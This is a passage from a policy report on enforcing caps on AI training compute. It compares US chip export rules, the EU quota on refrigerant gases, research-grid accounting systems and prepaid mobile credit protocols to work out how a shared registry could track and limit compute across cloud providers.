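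The limit is a ratio, so it has no fixed maximum. For every two more chips that Americans buy, one more can go to China. This may suit the rule's purpose, since BIS wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities didn't exceed those of the United States and that American customers didn't face delays. A training licence with this kind of limit would have the same weakness as Dean and Larsen's proposed limit on the share of compute that a company spends on certain research, because the permitted amount would grow with total compute.

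The ratio is also harder to verify than a fixed quota, because someone has to know both how many chips went to China and how many stayed in the United States, where a buyer might later resell them. The applicant supplies the American figure in its application, and BIS promises to check parts of the certification routinely. If several companies exported the same chip, each would also need to know the others' shipments to be sure of the total.

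The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to check the chips' technical specifications, including their total processing performance (TPP), before a shipment leaves. The laboratory can choose a sample to test rather than testing every chip, and it can't have a financial interest in any party to the deal. A compute registry that converted accelerator-hours at a fixed rate would need similar tests, because an error in the rate for one type of chip would affect every developer that used that chip.

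### The 2026 limit on remote access

BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations didn't cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it repeated this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip because of controls on shipping could therefore rent one in a third country.

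The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap by regulating the chips, without treating cloud computing itself as an export. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that exceeds the threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, for customers from China and the other listed countries. A customer based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

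A data centre's owner or operator may also need a licence for chips already installed if the data centre begins to provide such customers with more than the threshold. Data centres that were doing this before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue. BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

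BIS also began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Regular reports should help BIS track where the chips are, but it would also need usage records to estimate how much computation the chips perform.

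The rule's legal reach may be its most useful feature for a compute licence. The American government can put conditions on data centres abroad because they depend on chips made with American technology. It could in principle require Providers A, B and C to send usage records to a registry as a condition of receiving more accelerators, even though they are in three jurisdictions. Other governments might object to Washington regulating their cloud companies this way, and a provider with enough chips from elsewhere could refuse.

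### What counts as a linked data centre

The rule adds up capacity across buildings only if they are "linked data centers". These are facilities on a shared network that pool resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. They needn't be near one another.

An operator might have three sites, each providing 300 H100s to Chinese companies. If it runs them as separate systems, each site accounts for about 4.7 million TPP, far below the threshold. If its software moves work freely among the sites, they count as linked, and the licence requirement applies because the total is 14.2 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS might combine them, and to consider separating the hardware that serves Chinese companies.

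Given that advice, an operator may disconnect its sites so that it can keep all 900 chips in use without a licence. This would still make it harder for a customer to use all the chips for one training run, but it wouldn't reduce the total computation available to the customer.

The rule combines facilities according to how they are connected, and it doesn't seem to combine everything one customer rents. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated cloud companies. Each company provides 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the developer has access to 33 million. If the developer's own software connected the three groups of chips over the internet, the data centres could arguably count as linked. But the three companies might all be unaware of the connection, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge. Adding up a customer's usage across providers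 would require information that this rule doesn't make them share.

It is also somewhat unclear whether to count many small customers in one data centre together or separately, because BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". If 20 unrelated Chinese companies rented 100 H100s each, their combined compute would exceed the threshold even though each company would be far below it. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment to BIS on both the threshold and how to aggregate compute. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

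A metered licence would avoid some of these questions. If the registry counted every accelerator-hour against the customer's licence, the connections between buildings would matter only for deciding whether the hours belonged to the same training run.

### How much computation a capacity limit allows

A TPP limit restricts how fast a customer can compute. To find the total, a regulator also needs the length of the numbers, the utilisation and the time. For a limit of T, with numbers b bits long, utilisation u and t seconds of work, the total is

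FLOP = (T × 10^12 ÷ b) × u × t.

The part in brackets is the peak number of operations per second. For the remote-access threshold, with 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and a year of 3.15×10^7 seconds, this gives

(12,000,000 × 10^12 ÷ 16) × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP.

The table shows the same calculation for the two Diffusion Rule limits, and how long the chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP, the size of the licence in the earlier example.

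| Limit | TPP | H100s | FLOP per year | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation (2025) | 790 million | 50,000 | 6.2×10^26 | 59 days |
| One year's allowance for a consignee (2025) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2.1×10^25 | 4.7 years |
| Remote-access threshold (2026) | 12 million | 760 | 9.5×10^24 | 10.6 years |

Chips at the remote-access threshold would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after 386 days and 10^26 FLOP during the eleventh year. The data centre would still comply, because using the chips doesn't reduce the capacity the rule allows.

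Few developers would spend a decade training one model. In 90 days, 760 H100s perform only about 2.3×10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is a serious obstacle to training a very large model at a single data centre. BIS wanted to keep these customers from using computing power on a scale suitable for training or running advanced models, and a capacity limit may be enough for that. Such a limit is also far easier to enforce than a cap on training compute, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they were used for.

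The obstacle gets smaller as training methods improve. If a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the same 760 chips would need a year instead of a decade. Switching to 8-bit numbers would also double the yearly total, to 1.9×10^25 FLOP, without changing the chips' TPP.

The consignee allowance in the Diffusion Rule was weaker than its yearly figure suggests, because it limited only each year's purchases, and a company would have kept the chips it had already bought. A company that bought 1,700 H100s at the start of each year would have had 5,100 by the third. At 40% utilisation, its chips would have performed 2.1×10^25 FLOP in the first year, 4.2×10^25 in the second and 6.4×10^25 in the third. The running total would have reached 10^26 FLOP after about two years and seven months. BIS described the yearly quantity as well below what a developer needs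 to train the most advanced models, which is reasonable for one year's purchases but less so for several years' combined.

A regulator could turn a capacity limit into a rough cap on compute by adding an end date. Chips totalling 12 million TPP, running at peak speed with 16-bit numbers, would take 154 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If the customer lost access after 154 days, it could not have exceeded that total, however efficient its software. If the customer might use 8-bit numbers, the regulator would have to limit access to 77 days. The provider would need to count only chips and days, not measure utilisation.

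This is the same as counting every accelerator-hour at peak throughput, so it would also penalise developers for inefficiency and idle chips. The end date would have to apply to the developer at other data centres too. Otherwise, the developer could save its partly trained model on the last day and continue training with another provider the next morning.

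## The EU quota for refrigerant gases

The European Union designed its limit on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to stop a company's next shipment once its quota is used up, whereas the American export system could report that a licence was used up and still accept the next shipment. HFCs are gases used for cooling in refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps, and many of them warm the climate over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A company can import HFCs through several member states, but every import should count against its single yearly quota. This is probably the closest working parallel to a compute licence shared among providers in different countries.

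### One unit for many gases

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) sets the rules. By 31 December each year, the European Commission divides the next year's quota among companies that produce or import HFCs, mostly according to how much they put on the market in recent years. A smaller reserve goes to newcomers and to companies that want to grow. Companies pay €3 per tonne and can use the quota only in the calendar year it is allocated for.

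The total quota is shrinking quickly. It is 24.3% of the 2015 baseline in 2025 and 2026, and will be 12.3% from 2027 and 5.2% from 2030, according to *Illegal refrigeration trade* (Mašíčková, 2026), a presentation for the Czech environment ministry. The EU plans to reach zero in 2050. In 2027, the quota will fall from about 43 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to about 22 million, according to *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime.

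To convert a gas into tonnes of CO2 equivalent, an importer multiplies its weight in tonnes by its global warming potential. This is the warming that a kilogram of the gas causes over 100 years, compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. R410A, a common gas in air conditioners, has a global warming potential of 2,088, so a shipment of 10,000 kg uses

10 × 2,088 = 20,880 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

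Ten tonnes of R134a, which has a global warming potential of 1,430, use 14,300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent from the quota. The law fixes each gas's global warming potential, so customs officers don't have to estimate it.

The quota counts all the gas as if it will escape, although much of it stays sealed in equipment for years. An importer uses the same amount of quota even if its customers' equipment never leaks. This is much like counting every accelerator-hour at peak throughput.

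### How one import reduces the balance

An import of bulk gas, meaning gas in cylinders or tanks, goes through four steps:

1. The company registers in the F-gas Portal, the Commission's database of companies and quotas. It gives its tax and customs numbers, a bank statement and a physical address. The Commission aims to process registrations within ten working days, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for EU undertakings on how to register in the F-gas Portal*. A valid registration counts as the import licence.
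2. When the gas arrives, the importer files a customs declaration. It enters its registration number, the net weight in kilograms and the tonnes of CO2 equivalent, as the European Commission's *Enforcement of F-gas Regulation* (2025) explains.
3. The national customs system sends these details to the Portal through the EU Single Window, a network that connects customs systems to other official databases. The Portal checks that the registration is valid for this type of import and that the company has enough quota.
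4. If the check succeeds, customs can release the gas onto the EU market and report the release to the Portal, which reduces the company's balance. If it fails, customs must refuse to release the gas.

Suppose a company has 30,000 tonnes of quota left. It imports the 10,000 kg of R410A through Antwerp, in Belgium, which leaves 9,120 tonnes. If it tries to import 10,000 kg of R134a through Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, the Dutch office should refuse, because the shipment needs 14,300 tonnes. The company could still import 6,000 kg of R134a.

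The Commission designed the system to connect more than 2,500 customs offices in 27 countries to one database. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *EU licensing & custom controls* (2025), a presentation by a Commission official, calls it a "debit system" with real-time accounting of quotas. The Portal has to debit or reserve quota before customs releases the goods, because otherwise an importer could use the same quota at both Antwerp and Rotterdam.

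### Outages and corrections

The articles of the European Union regulation that create the Portal and the customs checks don't include a procedure for when customs can't connect to the Portal, but they require customs to verify the importer's quota before releasing the goods. On a strict reading, an officer who couldn't connect would have to check the quota some other way or hold the shipment.

Those articles also have no rule for adjusting the balance when an importer corrects the weight on a customs declaration. They cover corrections only when one company has transferred quota to another. Everyone involved must agree to the correction, the applicant must prove a clerical error, and the request must reach the Commission by 31 March of the following year. The Commission must refuse any correction that would reduce the entitlements of a company not party to the transfer. Importers also file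 yearly reports, with independent audits for large quantities, which give the authorities a second chance to find mistakes.

A compute registry would need explicit rules for both problems. Stopping all work during an outage would be expensive, while letting it continue briefly would reduce accuracy only slightly. The 40,000 accelerators in the earlier licence example perform about 1.2×10^23 FLOP in two hours, which is 0.1% of the licence. A registry could therefore let providers continue for a few hours without a connection, then require them to stop.

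### How far the automatic debit has spread

Member states had to start connecting their customs systems in March 2025. In February 2026, the Environmental Investigation Agency found it unclear which of them had done so for these gases, and thought Belgium might be the only one. That was probably too pessimistic, because *CERTEX* (2025), published by SGS, which sells customs services, reports that the Dutch connection went live on 13 September 2025, seven weeks late.

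Ireland had started with exports, for which Irish Revenue's *Customs Single Window/CERTEX* (2026) scheduled automatic checks for May 2026. These checks only confirm that the exporter is registered and don't involve a quota balance. For imports, where the quota applies, Irish Revenue's *EU Single Window Environment for Customs/CERTEX* still said that details would come later.

Transit is a separate gap because goods can cross EU countries without full customs controls, and smugglers have often diverted HFCs onto the market along the way. Poland's transit system, NCTS2 PLUS, has made automatic checks since 16 March 2026, according to the broker Gerlach Customs. Dutch Customs' *ODB Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave no final date for connecting Dutch transit declarations.

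The rollout therefore seems to be partial in late 2026, and there appears to be no public count of the imports the Portal debits automatically. Delays are common in EU customs technology. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes legal action against fourteen member states for falling behind on the wider customs systems. Countries sharing a compute registry might have no body like the Commission that could take them to court over similar delays.

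Partial coverage is a serious weakness because goods move freely inside the EU. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that smugglers often bring HFCs in through countries with weaker controls, such as Bulgaria or Romania, and sell them across the bloc. A developer could similarly move its work to a cloud provider that had not yet connected to the registry.

### One owner, one quota

A company could try to get more quota by setting up additional firms. A representative of one gas supplier told the Environmental Investigation Agency's undercover investigators that a small firm could expect only about 5,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, enough for 2.4 tonnes of R410A. Ten such firms would together have enough for 24 tonnes.

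The EU therefore treats all companies with the same beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls them, as a single company when it allocates quota. Normally only the first to register receives quota, although the owner can choose another. The Commission usually combines the companies' past sales when it calculates the allocation, so a genuine group doesn't lose credit for them.

Several other rules make it harder to set up a company just to obtain quota. Only one company can register at each physical address, and it must have staff and equipment there. Each tax number and customs number can appear only once in the Portal. Newcomers need three years' experience in trading chemicals or servicing cooling equipment. They also can't pass their quota on. Without that rule, a firm that never imported any gas could have sold 5,000 tonnes of quota for about €80,000 in mid-2025, when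 the price was about €16 per tonne.

A licensing authority could use the ownership rule almost unchanged. Without it, a developer with three subsidiaries could obtain three licences for 10^26 FLOP each and put all the computation into one model. But the rule works only if the authority knows who really owns each company, and it doesn't cover independent companies that cooperate. Counting formal partners as one developer, as Casper and colleagues propose, would cover some of these cases.

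### Gas inside imported equipment

An importer could avoid a quota on cylinders by bringing in air conditioners that already contain the gas. The EU counts this gas too. The equipment importer obtains an authorisation from an established quota holder rather than receiving quota directly, and both companies record the deal in the Portal.

The holder's quota falls when it grants the authorisation, even if the equipment arrives much later. If each air conditioner contains 1 kg of R410A, an importer of 10,000 units needs authorisations for 20,880 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The importer can use them itself or delegate them to another importer, which can't delegate them again. Companies are exempt if the equipment they import in a year contains less than 10 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so a company could import up to four of these air conditioners a year without authorisations.

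Debiting the quota early prevents the holder from using the same tonnes twice, but it also weakens the yearly limit. Ordinary quota expires on 31 December, but the European Commission lets importers keep authorisations until they have used them up. A company could collect authorisations in 2026 and use them in 2027, after the total quota has almost halved.

Partly trained models pose a similar problem, because a developer could buy one from a country without compute licences and finish training it at home. Under the EU's approach, the developer would have to show that someone's licence already covered the compute used in the earlier training, or count that compute against its own licence.

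### How much gas escapes the quota

As the quota has fallen, HFC prices have risen more than tenfold since 2014, which makes smuggling very profitable. Mašíčková gives the example of a 12 kg bottle that costs €40–50 on the route from China to Türkiye. It sells for €200–250 on the EU's black market and €500–700 on the legal market.

Estimates of the illegal trade use different methods. The Environmental Investigation Agency analysed customs data for 2018 and concluded that companies had illegally put as much as 16.3 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in bulk gas on the market, over 16% of that year's quota. The figure excludes gas already inside equipment and anything hidden from customs. The group's 2021 investigation suggested that illegal trade equalled 20–30% of legal trade, according to TRT World. In 2022, the European industry estimated that illegal gas could be up to 30% of the market.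 The industry loses sales to smugglers, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

A 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hessen found that about 25% of the R134a in use there was illegal, and that 68% of respondents didn't know whether quota covered the gas they bought. The survey covered only one gas, one trade and one region. The customs analysis is the best basis for judging how many importers exceed their quotas, but it is old and misses concealed shipments.

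Companies' own reports suggest a much smaller problem. The European Environment Agency's 2024 report found only a "few cases" in which importers exceeded their quotas, according to Cooling Post. The two findings cover different years, but a company that knowingly exceeds its quota is unlikely to report it. A compute registry that relied on developers' declarations could miss training above the cap for the same reason.

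Seizures are a poor measure of the illegal trade because they also depend on how hard officials look. The Environmental Investigation Agency recorded seizures of about 250 tonnes of gas in 2023 and 670 tonnes in 2024. Even if all 670 tonnes had been R404A, which has a high global warming potential of 3,922, they would have amounted to only 2.6 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about a sixth of the group's estimate of the trade in 2018.

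It is too early to know what the automatic checks have changed. The jump in seizures came before the first connections, and the lower count for 2025 may only reflect late reporting. The industry body EFCTC reports that large cases have continued, with 48 tonnes in Spain in December 2025 and 24 tonnes in Italy in February 2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that traders now sell gases with very high warming potentials less openly, but links this to a ban on using them to service refrigeration equipment.

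The checks should make it much harder for a registered importer to declare more gas than its quota allows. They can't detect gas that nobody declares, and EU law doesn't require later sellers to prove that quota covers what they sell. A representative of an Italian distributor told the group's investigators that the business had quota for about 3,200 cylinders a year but sold 6,000 to 7,000. The company rejected the group's findings. Germany has required proof of quota throughout the supply chain since 2021, but the Commission hasn't yet used its power to introduce tracing across the EU.

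### What a compute registry could copy

The most valuable feature to copy is that customs can refuse a shipment before the gas is used. A container can wait at the port while customs checks the quota, but a training run has no natural stopping point, so the registry would have to approve it in blocks, as with the weekly declarations suggested earlier for Provider A. The registry could then refuse a block before it ran, and the developer could save the partly trained model and continue if the refusal was a mistake.

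Gas is also easier to measure, because an inspector can weigh a cylinder and send a sample to a laboratory. The laboratory test matters because the quota debit depends on the type of gas as well as its weight. The Polish organisation Prozon tested gas that a supplier had offered as R449A, which has a global warming potential of 1,397, and found that it was R404A. An importer that gave customs the same false label would avoid almost two-thirds of the debit without changing the weight. A cloud provider could similarly understate its compute by reporting H100s as A100s.

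The customs check doesn't apply to gas produced inside the EU, because it never crosses the border. Producers need quota as well, but the authorities rely on reports and audits instead. Developers with their own data centres are in a similar position.

The EU's labelling rule for exempt gas would help with mixed workloads. HFCs for certain purposes, such as destruction, export or military equipment, don't need quota, but their containers must carry a label stating the purpose, and unlabelled gas counts against the quota. A registry could likewise count every accelerator-hour as training unless the provider had recorded another use in advance. Inspectors would still have to check the records for false entries, as they check gas containers for false labels.

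A company that exceeds its HFC quota loses twice the excess from its next allocation. Under the same rule, a developer that exceeded its compute cap by 10^25 FLOP would lose 2×10^25 FLOP from its next licence. The penalty works for gas because most importers want quota again the following year. It would be a weaker deterrent for a developer that expected its current model to be valuable enough to justify losing part of its next licence.

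## Research computing grids and prepaid mobile credit

A training run draws on its quota continuously, unlike a gas shipment, in the same way that a scientist's job uses time on a shared computer or a phone call uses prepaid credit. Universities and phone companies have therefore had to work out how several operators can charge one balance while a job or call is still in progress.

### One allocation for six computing centres

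SweGrid linked computing clusters at six Swedish research centres into a "grid", so that a researcher could send a job to any of them. A national committee gave each research project a monthly number of node-hours, a node being one computer in a cluster. The project could spend them all at one centre or spread them over several. In *A Coordinated Accounting Solution for SweGrid*, Elmroth, Gardfjäll and colleagues (2003) proposed a shared bank to keep count. Their design for the SweGrid Accounting System (SGAS) charges for a job in four steps:

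1. The researcher sends the job to a centre, names the project that will pay, and estimates how long the job will run.
2. The centre asks the bank to put a hold on enough of the project's balance to cover the estimate. The bank refuses if the balance is too small.
3. If the bank agrees, the centre runs the job.
4. The centre sends the bank a usage record. The bank charges for the time the job took and returns the rest of the hold to the project.

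The hold is there to stop a researcher with 1,000 credits from starting six 1,000-credit jobs at different centres at once. It has a time limit because a centre that crashed after obtaining a hold could otherwise lock up part of the project's balance permanently. The designers also considered charging before the job, but nobody knows exactly how long a job will take. They thought charging continuously would put too heavy a load on the bank.

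A single hold suits a job that lasts hours or days, but for a long training run it would tie up too much of the licence. In the earlier licence example, Provider A would have to reserve 5×10^25 FLOP, half the cap, on the first day, and the developer couldn't move any of that work to Provider B without changing the hold.

The design also relied heavily on trust, because the researcher's credentials let the centre charge the account and nothing would have protected the project from a fraudulent centre. Elmroth and colleagues suggested a stricter version in which the bank would grant a hold only after seeing a contract, signed by both sides, that stated the price and the estimated running time. Under a compute licence, two signatures would stop a provider from overcharging a developer but would do little about under-reporting, since the developer would gladly sign a record that was too low.

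In *An OGSA-Based Accounting System for Allocation Enforcement across HPC Centers* (2004), Sandholm, Gardfjäll and colleagues reported that the centres were installing SGAS. In *Scalable Grid‐wide capacity allocation with the SweGrid Accounting System (SGAS)* (2008), Gardfjäll, Elmroth and colleagues tested its speed in a long series of experiments. They found that checking quotas did not limit how many jobs the submission software could handle. This is good evidence that a shared bank can keep up with many small jobs, and a compute registry would have far fewer requests to process. The experiments did not examine cheating.

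### What happened when a project ran out of hours

Before SGAS, the Swedish centres treated overspending leniently, according to a survey by Elmroth and colleagues. The centre in Linköping let most projects that had used up their hours keep running jobs at a lower priority, and shut out only test projects. Umeå also lowered the priority of heavy users. Stockholm had no enforcement, and sent an email if a project's use differed noticeably from its allocation. Its staff had concluded that enforcement wouldn't improve the use of the machines, because researchers' workloads varied from month to month.

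That policy makes sense for a research cluster, because an overdrawn project barely affects other researchers if the machines would otherwise be idle. But a regulator who sets a compute cap wants the training to stop even if thousands of chips are free.

SGAS enforced limits more strictly than the centres had before, but still allowed some leeway. Sandholm and colleagues call its enforcement "soft real-time". The centres would check the balance as each job arrived, and the 2003 design was expected to let projects exceed it slightly for a while. If a centre couldn't reach the bank, it would run the job anyway, store the usage record and send it later. Elmroth and colleagues thought it unacceptable to turn away every job because the bank was down.

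The record-keeping may have outlasted the enforcement. By 2016, computing organisations in Sweden, Norway and Finland depended on SGAS to report processor and storage use, according to *A Nordic accounting system for Grid & HPC systems* (2016) by NeIC, which coordinates Nordic research computing. NeIC's *SGAS* describes the software as a server and a program that reports usage, and doesn't mention a bank.

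### Common records for unlike machines

APEL, the accounting system for Europe's research grid, only records usage. At each computing centre, a program reads the log of finished jobs, adds the user's identity and writes a usage record in a standard format. The centre then sends its records through a messaging service to a central repository (Corbett, *EGI Accounting*, 2024). APEL has run since 2004, and when Gordon and Pullinger wrote *APEL for Accounting*, the repository held data on 2.5 billion jobs from several continents.

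The record format in EGI's *Grid Accounting* requires the name of the site, the machine that accepted the job and the job's local number, which together should allow the repository to detect duplicate records. A centre can also keep its own accounting system. According to EGEE, an earlier European grid project, APEL accepted records that Nordic centres had collected with SGAS. Cloud providers could similarly keep their billing systems and convert the results to a shared format such as FOCUS.

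Missing records are harder to notice than duplicates, because a centre that sends nothing may have had no jobs. STFC's *APEL Data Validation*, a site run by the British research body that maintains APEL, shows when each centre last reported and whether its records match those in the repository. A compute registry could require daily reports, even when usage was zero, so that a missing report would always be a warning sign.

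Grid operators compare different types of machine using a benchmark, a set of test programs that gives each machine a score. They multiply the hours a job took by the score of the machine that ran it. This works only if everyone scores machines the same way. Piro and Kant (2006) found that some centres with mixed hardware published the score of their slowest machines, while others published a weighted average. A cloud provider whose accelerators were half A100s and half H100s would report less than half of its peak capacity if it used the A100 figure for every chip.

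Changing the benchmark also changes the unit. *HEPscore in Accounting* (2022), a presentation on giving APEL a new benchmark, includes a sample record of a job that ran for 47,248 seconds, or 13.1 hours. The machine scores 11.4 on the old benchmark and 15.3 on the new one, so the job amounts to 150 old units or 201 new ones. If a project's balance were in old units, deducting the job in new units would take a third too much. APEL's developers planned to allow both scores in each record and to label every total with the benchmark used. A compute licence should probably keep the same conversion rates until it ends.

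US researchers have used both machine-specific and general balances. XSEDE, a government-funded programme that ended in 2022, gave projects time on particular supercomputers and converted that time when a project moved to another machine. Its successor, ACCESS, gives projects general credits, which they exchange for time on the machines they choose. A machine-specific balance may also need converting when its machine shuts down. NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, will shut down its Dardel machine on 1 January 2027 and scale the remaining allocations for use on a new one, Arrhenius.

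### What a late report costs

APEL collects records after the work is finished and doesn't decide whether a job may start. If a compute registry worked this way, it could order a stop only when the reports showed that the cap had gone. By then, the developer would have kept training for as long as the reports took to arrive:

overshoot = compute used per day × delay in days.

The three providers in the licence example use 1.38×10^24 FLOP a day between them, which is 1.4% of the cap.

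| Reporting delay | Compute used beyond the cap | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.8×10^22 FLOP | 0.06% |
| 1 day | 1.4×10^24 FLOP | 1.4% |
| 7 days | 9.7×10^24 FLOP | 10% |
| 30 days | 4.1×10^25 FLOP | 41% |

With a monthly billing cycle, a developer could therefore overshoot by about 40%, four times what US export officials tolerate on a licence. The registry could compensate by telling the providers to stop early. If reports took a week, it would give the order once the recorded balance fell to 9.7×10^24 FLOP. But a developer could still overshoot by renting twice as many chips for the last week, and one whose chips had been idle that week would have to stop too soon.

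### Two providers and the last of the balance

Even with instant reports, providers that check the balance at the same moment can together use more than remains, as in the earlier example. If 7×10^23 FLOP remain, Provider A sees enough for another day's work (6.9×10^23) and Provider B sees enough for its own (5.2×10^23), so both start.

If the registry checks the balance and deducts from it in separate steps, another provider can check in between. So when A asks for 6.9×10^23 FLOP, the registry has to check the balance and set that amount aside in a single operation, before it handles any other request on the same licence. That leaves only about 10^22 FLOP when B makes its request, enough for less than half an hour of B's work.

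If the registry has servers in several countries and each approves requests from its own copy of the balance, the same problem returns. The SGAS design avoids this by assigning each group of users one bank, though the grid can have many banks. A compute registry could likewise give each licence one home server, which every provider would have to query.

### How a phone network spends prepaid credit

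Mobile operators solved a very similar problem for prepaid customers, who may make a call and download data at the same time from one account. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (RFC 8506; Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019) is an internet standard that sets out how the equipment providing a service exchanges messages with the server that holds the customer's account. The server belongs to the customer's home network, but another operator can provide the service if it has an agreement with that network, as when the customer is travelling abroad.

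The server grants credit in slices. Suppose a customer has $10 and starts a download that costs 10 cents per megabyte. The server reserves $2 and lets the network deliver 20 megabytes. When these run out, the network reports the use, and the server deducts the $2 and reserves another $2. The customer stops the download at 30 megabytes. The network reports the last 10, and the server deducts $1 and returns the unused $1, which leaves the customer with $7.

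The network doesn't need an estimate of how long the download will last, whereas an SGAS user would have to estimate how long a job will run. The network should request the next slice well before the current one runs out, to avoid interrupting the service. The standard also allows a balance check without a reservation, but Bertz and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee any credit will be left when the network tries to charge for the service.

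### Reserve, use and settle

A compute registry could combine the phone network's slices with the usage records of the research grids. For each licence it would keep the drawdown and the total of all open reservations. The amount still available would be

available = cap − drawdown − open reservations.

Each slice would go through these steps:

1. The provider sends the licence number, a request number that it will never use again, and the amount of compute it wants for the next period.
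2. In one operation, the registry checks that enough is available and records the reservation. It replies with the amount granted and an expiry time. If too little is available, it offers what there is.
3. The provider runs the work and counts the compute used. It requests another slice before this one runs out, and pauses the work if the slice is used up before the registry has granted more.
4. The provider reports the amount used. The registry adds this to the drawdown and closes the reservation, so the unused part becomes available to all three providers again.

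The table shows this procedure applied to the last 7×10^23 FLOP of the licence. All amounts are in units of 10^23 FLOP, so the cap is 1,000.

| Event | Drawdown | Open reservations | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 993.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| A reserves a day's work | 993.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| B asks for 5.2 and gets 0.1 | 993.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| A's cluster fails, and A reports 4.0 used | 997.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
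| B reports 0.1 used and reserves the rest | 997.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| B reports 2.9 used | 1,000.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns always add up to the cap, so the developer can't exceed it unless a provider uses more than it reserved or reports less than it used.

Reservations can't rule out either of these. Bertz and colleagues note that a network may report more use than it was granted. For a phone company, this means a small loss. Under a compute licence, the provider would need software that pauses the job when its slice is used up, and the regulator would need audits to catch false reports.

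The size of a slice also depends on how the licence counts compute. If it counts a fixed amount for each accelerator-hour, Provider A knows exactly how much of the cap a day will use. If it counts measured operations, A has to guess how efficiently the developer's program will run. To be cautious, A would reserve enough for peak throughput, which in the example is 1.7×10^24 FLOP a day, then use 40% of it and return the rest. Bertz and colleagues recommend similar caution when a phone tariff is about to rise. The server should assume that the customer will use the whole slice at the higher price.

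### Lost messages and corrections

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and providers sometimes resend a message that got no answer. If the registry charged Provider C's daily report of 1.7×10^23 FLOP twice, the developer would lose three hours of work by all three providers. In the phone standard, every message has a session number and a request number, which together let the server recognise a repeat. A compute registry should answer a repeated message with its original reply and leave the balance unchanged. This matters for requests as well as reports, since a repeated request could reserve the same compute twice. Bertz and colleagues advise that only one part of the system should check for duplicates.

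A provider that loses its connection to the registry can safely finish the slice it has already reserved. A day's slice would therefore cover most short failures, making the few hours of grace suggested earlier for customs-style checks unnecessary. If the slice runs out before the connection returns, the provider needs a rule for whether the job may continue. The phone standard lets operators end the service, try another server before ending it, or continue without approval, with ending the service as the default. That default would be right for a compute licence too, because the developer can save the partly trained model and resume later. Continuing would be closer to the Swedish approach, and could make sense only if the regulator cared more about avoiding interruptions than about a firm cap.

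A compute registry should handle expired reservations differently from SGAS and the phone standard. In both systems, the server releases a reservation after long enough without contact, so that the customer doesn't lose credit after a crash. But a provider that has lost contact may still be computing. Suppose Provider C reserves 1.2×10^24 FLOP for a week's work, loses its connection on the first day, and still uses the full amount. If the registry releases the reservation when it expires, Providers A and B can use the same allowance again, and the developer ends up 1.2% over the cap.

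The registry should instead treat an expired reservation as fully used until C reports. If C's chips were idle, the registry can then return the unused amount. This would sometimes leave an honest developer short for a few days, but the error would never let anyone exceed the cap.

Providers will also find mistakes in reports they have already settled. The phone standard has a refund message, which the network should store and resend if the connection fails. For a compute licence, the registry could add a correction that refers to the old entry, so that auditors can see both. It should immediately apply corrections that increase the drawdown, but someone should check the evidence before it applies a decrease, because that would allow more training.

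A late increase can still push the balance below zero. If Provider A discovers after the run ends that it under-reported a week's work by a tenth, the drawdown rises by 4.8×10^23 FLOP, and nobody can undo the training. The registry could cover two such mistakes by withholding 1% of the cap until auditors have checked the main records.

### The final slice

When a phone customer's credit is nearly gone, the server can mark a slice as the last one and specify what the network should do when that slice is used up. The network may end the service, redirect the customer to a page for buying more credit, or restrict them to certain services. The server can also grant a slice of zero, which means the service should stop at once.

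Each of these has a fairly close equivalent in a compute licence. The provider could shut down the job, refer the developer to the regulator for a larger licence, or let the developer use the chips only for unlicensed work such as answering users' questions. The last option would do less harm to a company with a long rental contract, but it works only if the provider can tell training from inference.

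The developer would need much more warning than a phone customer. Developers commonly make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, and a run that stops before this phase ends may produce a noticeably worse model. The registry could show the developer the available balance throughout the run and issue a formal warning when, say, ten days' work remained. In the example, the warning would come at 1.4×10^25 FLOP.

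### Balance stranded with one provider

The main drawback of reservations is the lost flexibility mentioned earlier. If the three providers each reserve a week's work, they tie up 9.7×10^24 FLOP, the same amount by which a week's reporting delay would let the developer overshoot. With reservations, the developer risks running short of compute instead of exceeding the cap.

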